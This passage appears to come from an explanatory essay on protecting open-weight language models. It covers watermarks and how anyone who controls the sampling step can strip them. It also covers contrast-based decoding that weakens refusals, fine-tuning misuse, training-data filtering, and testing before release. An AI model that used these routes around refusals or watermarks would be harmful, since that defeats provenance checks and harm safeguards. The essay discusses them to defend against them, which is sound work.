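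The same applies to activation capping and to watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify machine-written text. Anthropic warns that text from some Claude models may lack its watermark if a developer changes the temperature. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the sampling step and could remove any watermark added there. Si and colleagues note that researchers know little about how watermarks interact with steering methods.

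A safeguard for open weights therefore has to be part of the weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that current training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona, and they call for training that ties them to it more firmly. If a model refused a harmful request just as firmly under every prompt, there would be little difference between its predictions under two prompts to amplify. But this would not prevent misuse through fine-tuning, and a model that never left the assistant persona would be worse at the role-play that many users want.

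Developers could also leave dangerous technical material out of the training data. A contrast only reweights a model's own predictions, so it can't supply facts the model never learned. This protects against a narrower set of harms, because a model can write threats or propaganda without specialist knowledge. A user could also put the missing information in the prompt.

Developers can also test for the problem before they release a model. They have every logit and all the earlier snapshots, so they can measure how well refusals hold up under contrast as well as under fine-tuning. Testing before release matters because a company can't recall downloaded weights the way it can withdraw a feature from a hosted service.
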